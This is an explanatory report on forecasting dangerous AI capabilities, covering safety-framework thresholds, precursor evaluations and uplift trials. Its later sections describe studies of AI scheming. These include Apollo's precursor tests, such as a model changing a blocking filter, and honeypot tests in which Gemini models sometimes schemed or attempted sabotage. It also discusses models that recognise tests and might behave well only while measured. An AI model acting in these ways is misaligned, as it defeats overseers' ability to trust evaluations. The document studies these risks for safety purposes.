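METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are less capable than the leading ones, gives forecasting a much larger role. The developer picks warning scores on public benchmarks, well below the scores of human experts. It then fits scaling laws to predict how much compute its models would need to exceed the warning scores, and shares the estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months.

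A developer whose models reach the warning scores also has to write a safety case before each larger training run. This is a structured argument that the next model will not cross a hazardous threshold before the safeguards for it are in place. A third party has to approve the argument, and the developer has to halt if it trains beyond what the safety case allows. The requirement is a hold point like those reactor crews use, and it comes before the training run rather than after it.

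Developers following the template also publish two scores for each danger. They are confident that a model scoring below the first lacks the dangerous ability. The second is their best estimate of what a model with the ability would score. In an invented example, these scores are 50% and 70%, the current model scores 35%, and the scaling law predicts 44% for the next one. If past predictions have been off by up to 5 points, the next model should score no more than 49%, which is below the first score, so the training run can go ahead. The run after that would need a new safety case.

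METR leaves the scores blank for each developer to fill in. A scaling law can predict when a model will reach 50% on a biology test, but somebody still has to judge how dangerous a model with that score would be.

The reference figures in METR's template also show how much scores can rise from one model to the next. On ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, GPT-4o scored 57.4%, the early reasoning model o1-preview 73.1% and human experts 79%. A developer that had set its warning threshold at 60% and its danger threshold at 73% would have seen GPT-4o score below the first and o1-preview score above the second. A forecast based on pretraining compute would probably have missed this increase. The template partly allows for such gains by requiring full tests every six months even if compute has not grown.

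### Precursor tests checked against later results

A warning test is useful only if models pass it before they gain the ability it warns of. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checks whether this is true of tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of a model's developers or users.

In May 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, built two sets of tests for precursors to scheming and used them to assess GPT-4o. One set tested whether a model could reason about itself. For example, a model had to write an email containing a certain word, notice that a filter was blocking the word, and change the filter. The other set tested whether a model could keep track of what somebody else knew, for example by having it arrange a party without revealing a surprise. In December, Apollo published direct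 tests of scheming, in which a model had a goal and discovered that its developers or users wanted something else.

The researchers later ran both kinds of test on 22 models, 100 times each, at three levels of difficulty. At each level, they paired ten possible thresholds for the precursor score with ten for the scheming score. A good pair would support a rule such as "no model that scores below 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming". Some pairs produced few misses, but often only because the rule was almost trivially true. Some rules, for example, concerned scheming scores above 0.85, which few models could reach. Apollo judged the miss rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

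The hardest precursor tests should have been easier than the scheming tests, but they often depended on one unexpected insight, such as the model suspecting that something was altering its output. Even very capable models scored zero. Like readings from the wall detectors at Fort St. Vrain, scores on these tests could stay low while what they were meant to track rose.

Precursor scores correlated at 0.82 with a general measure of capability, while scheming scores correlated at 0.41, which was not statistically significant. Squaring these figures shows that general capability accounts for about 67% of the variation in precursor scores and 17% of the variation in scheming scores. The precursors therefore largely measured a model's overall capability. Apollo also tried to predict scheming scores directly from precursor scores, but the fit was poor. The fit was best for the easy versions, which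 nobody could have known in advance.

Apollo describes the study as small and informal. Its scheming tests also measure both ability and willingness, so a model that could scheme but was unwilling to would score low. A test of ability alone might have tracked the precursors better.

Apollo recommends testing the dangerous ability directly wherever possible. This avoids relying on a doubtful link between two tests, but it removes the buffer, because a model that passes a direct test already has the ability. A developer who follows this advice needs another source of early warning, such as running the direct test on finetuned weaker models or taking smaller steps between models.

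### Threshold decisions in 2025 and 2026

Companies have now made enough threshold decisions to show how they work in practice.

| Date | Model or company | Ability in question | Decision and basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Help with known biological weapons | Assumed, because Anthropic could not rule it out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | "High" in biology | Assumed as a precaution |
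| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated AI research | Ruled out, partly by subjective judgement |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Help with known weapons | Judged present after testing |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Replacing rare weapons experts | Judged absent, with some uncertainty |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Cyberattacks | Strongest yet in tests; no threshold in the policy |
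| November 2026 | Anthropic | Faster AI progress through automation | Judged met, from expectations about future models |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, known as ASL-3, although it had not established that the model needed them. OpenAI also took a precautionary approach with ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as "High" in biology, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

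Both decisions followed forecasts by the companies. In February 2025, Anthropic said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need the stronger safeguards, and in June OpenAI said it expected coming models to reach "High". These forecasts gave the companies time to prepare, but neither company published a predicted score or a margin of error, so nobody could later work out how accurate the forecasts had been.

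A company that assumes a model has crossed a threshold when it has not errs on the side of caution. Some legitimate users don't get answers, but the assumption provides protection if a test missed something. It also means that neither of these two cases provides a measurement of when a model crossed the threshold.

By September 2026, Anthropic was confident that its model had reached the first biological threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic thought, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not reached the second threshold. It kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous Fable model.

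The same system card reports the strongest overall cyber abilities of any model Anthropic had released. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so there was none to compare with these results, which were measured after training. Anthropic responded by widening the safety margin in the filters for Fable 5.1, the version open to everyone, so that they block some harmless and borderline requests along with the dangerous ones. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, available only to vetted users.

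Such a margin requires no forecast of the next model, and engineers can measure its downside by counting the harmless requests it blocks. But it protects only against misuse by customers, not against theft of the model or dangers that arise inside the company.

### A threshold met by expectation

Only the last row of the table shows a company declaring a threshold met because of a forecast. Under Anthropic's policy, AI research counts as automated if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress runs at double its previous rate, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. The policy measures this doubling against both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such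 help over at least three model generations.

Doubling the rate means making two normal years' gains in one year. In the policy's example, compute and the efficiency of methods each grow 3-fold in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this requires researchers to speed up by much more than a factor of two. If compute still grows 3-fold in the example, better methods have to supply the other 27-fold, which is three normal years of improvement in one. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI does not increase its supply. If labour and experiments matter about equally, tripling the rate of improvement takes roughly 9 times (3 squared) as much research labour. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times at the start, rising to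 perhaps 10 as the easier discoveries run out. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

How much AI speeds up researchers could therefore serve as a precursor signal. On Cotra's assumptions, the speed-up should pass factors of 2, 3 and 4 before overall progress doubles, but it is hard to measure. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. One reason was that a staff survey provided little evidence, because its sample was small, its questions were coarse, and people judge such effects poorly. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that research might accelerate substantially before AI could do the whole job.

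Testing the models directly was no longer conclusive either. When Anthropic ruled out the earlier form of this threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it said that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but they were too easy to reveal an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results looked roughly in line with the existing trend.

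According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic estimated in its August risk report that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the company's figures and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 means a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. No current measurement can distinguish the two. The interval around METR's later estimate, 1.3 to 3, corresponds to gains of 17-fold to 729-fold in the same example.

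On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. A day later, Anthropic said in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The statements are compatible because the first was about Mythos 5.2 alone, while the filing was about the direction of the company's research. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, had already argued that the acceleration observed so far was enough to meet the threshold.

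Anthropic was right to let expectations count. In an earlier version of the filing, it admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Benchmarks measure finished models, so a company that waits for them to prove a doubling will respond late. However, the statement is vague as a forecast, because it does not specify which models Anthropic means, how much they will speed up its research, or when. METR could not describe Anthropic's forecasts for future models because the company redacted them.

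In July 2026, Anthropic also narrowed the threshold itself, specifying that it would not count as met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The company says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady pace may indeed not lead there. But METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed the threshold within a week of that change, and outsiders cannot easily tell a clearer definition from a more lenient one. The same difficulty applies to the temperature limit that the HTTR's engineers raised. In Anthropic's favour, it declared the threshold met four months later under the narrower definition.

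Under the policy, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when they all have strong safety measures. Otherwise, the company plans to keep central records of all critical AI development, search them for signs of trouble and submit its risk reports to outside review.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A pause in general release does not by itself prevent a company from using new models in its own research, which is where the danger of recursive self-improvement arises. The six-week delay to pretraining that Anthropic began around the same time addresses that danger more directly. In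 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though he thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

### From capability to harm

Developers could correctly forecast a model's abilities and still not know what harm might result, just as researchers can correctly forecast exposure to a drug and still not know its effects. Developers try to link ability to harm by using threat models, which describe who might carry out an attack, what steps they would have to take and what currently prevents it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually create these threat models with experts in the field.

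Developers use a threat model to decide what to test. If experts think that novices fail because they lack laboratory skills, an AI model that cannot teach those skills should leave that obstacle in place. This inference depends on the experts being right about the obstacle. If the model can teach the skills, other obstacles may remain, so the Forum suggests moving on to a simulated attack, such as an uplift trial, which compares novices with and without the model.

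In a hypothetical trial, 5 of 20 people succeed without the model and 10 of another 20 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 25% to 50%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 54 percentage points, so the model may have had no effect. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 16 to 34 points. A trial of that size takes much longer than an automated test, and developers release new models every few months.

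A model's measured effect also depends on the comparison group. If the control group can use last year's model, each new model may seem to add little, even though five releases that each raise the success rate by a fifth together multiply it by about 2.5. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons avoids this problem by suggesting a fixed comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

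To estimate expected harm from a trial, developers would also need to know how often people attempt an attack. If there were 5 serious attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, one would succeed every 20 years on average. A model that doubled the chance of success would make that one every 10 years. The trial can help estimate only this doubling, and the estimate may not carry over from a harmless task at which a quarter of novices succeed to a real one at which almost everyone fails. Developers have to take the number of attempts from the threat model, and that number could rise if a capable assistant encouraged more people to try.

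Some thresholds are impractical to test with such trials. Anthropic's second biological threshold concerns whether a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes could do without one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Nobody is likely to recruit enough of these teams for a randomised comparison, so decisions about that threshold will probably still depend on expert judgement and narrower tests of skill.

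### When models recognise a test

Unlike a wing, an AI model might behave differently because engineers are measuring it. In November 2026, METR published research on 19 alignment tests, which check how a model chooses to behave, and 36 capability tests, which check what it can do. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart.

A model's ability to recognise tests weakens good results on alignment tests in particular. The model could behave well during the test and differently afterwards, so its score would be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Recognition does not prove that any model is doing this. A model could also hold back on capability tests, but it would have to hide an ability that its developers were trying to bring out through finetuning, better tools and repeated attempts.

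More realistic tests may help. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) gave Google's Gemini models coding tasks in the company's real alignment research code, with opportunities to misbehave. The models rarely recognised these as tests, and when they did, it was usually because a prompt encouraged them to act independently. They sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the researchers encouraged independence or gave them a hidden goal, but they did not scheme otherwise. METR's later finding does not conflict with this result, because it covers many tests and newer models. Together, the two results suggest that a test can lose its value as models improve.

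Safety frameworks increasingly depend on such tests, because Anthropic's third threshold concerns sabotage by the models themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Either would be unsafe because it would make a model look further from the threshold than it is.
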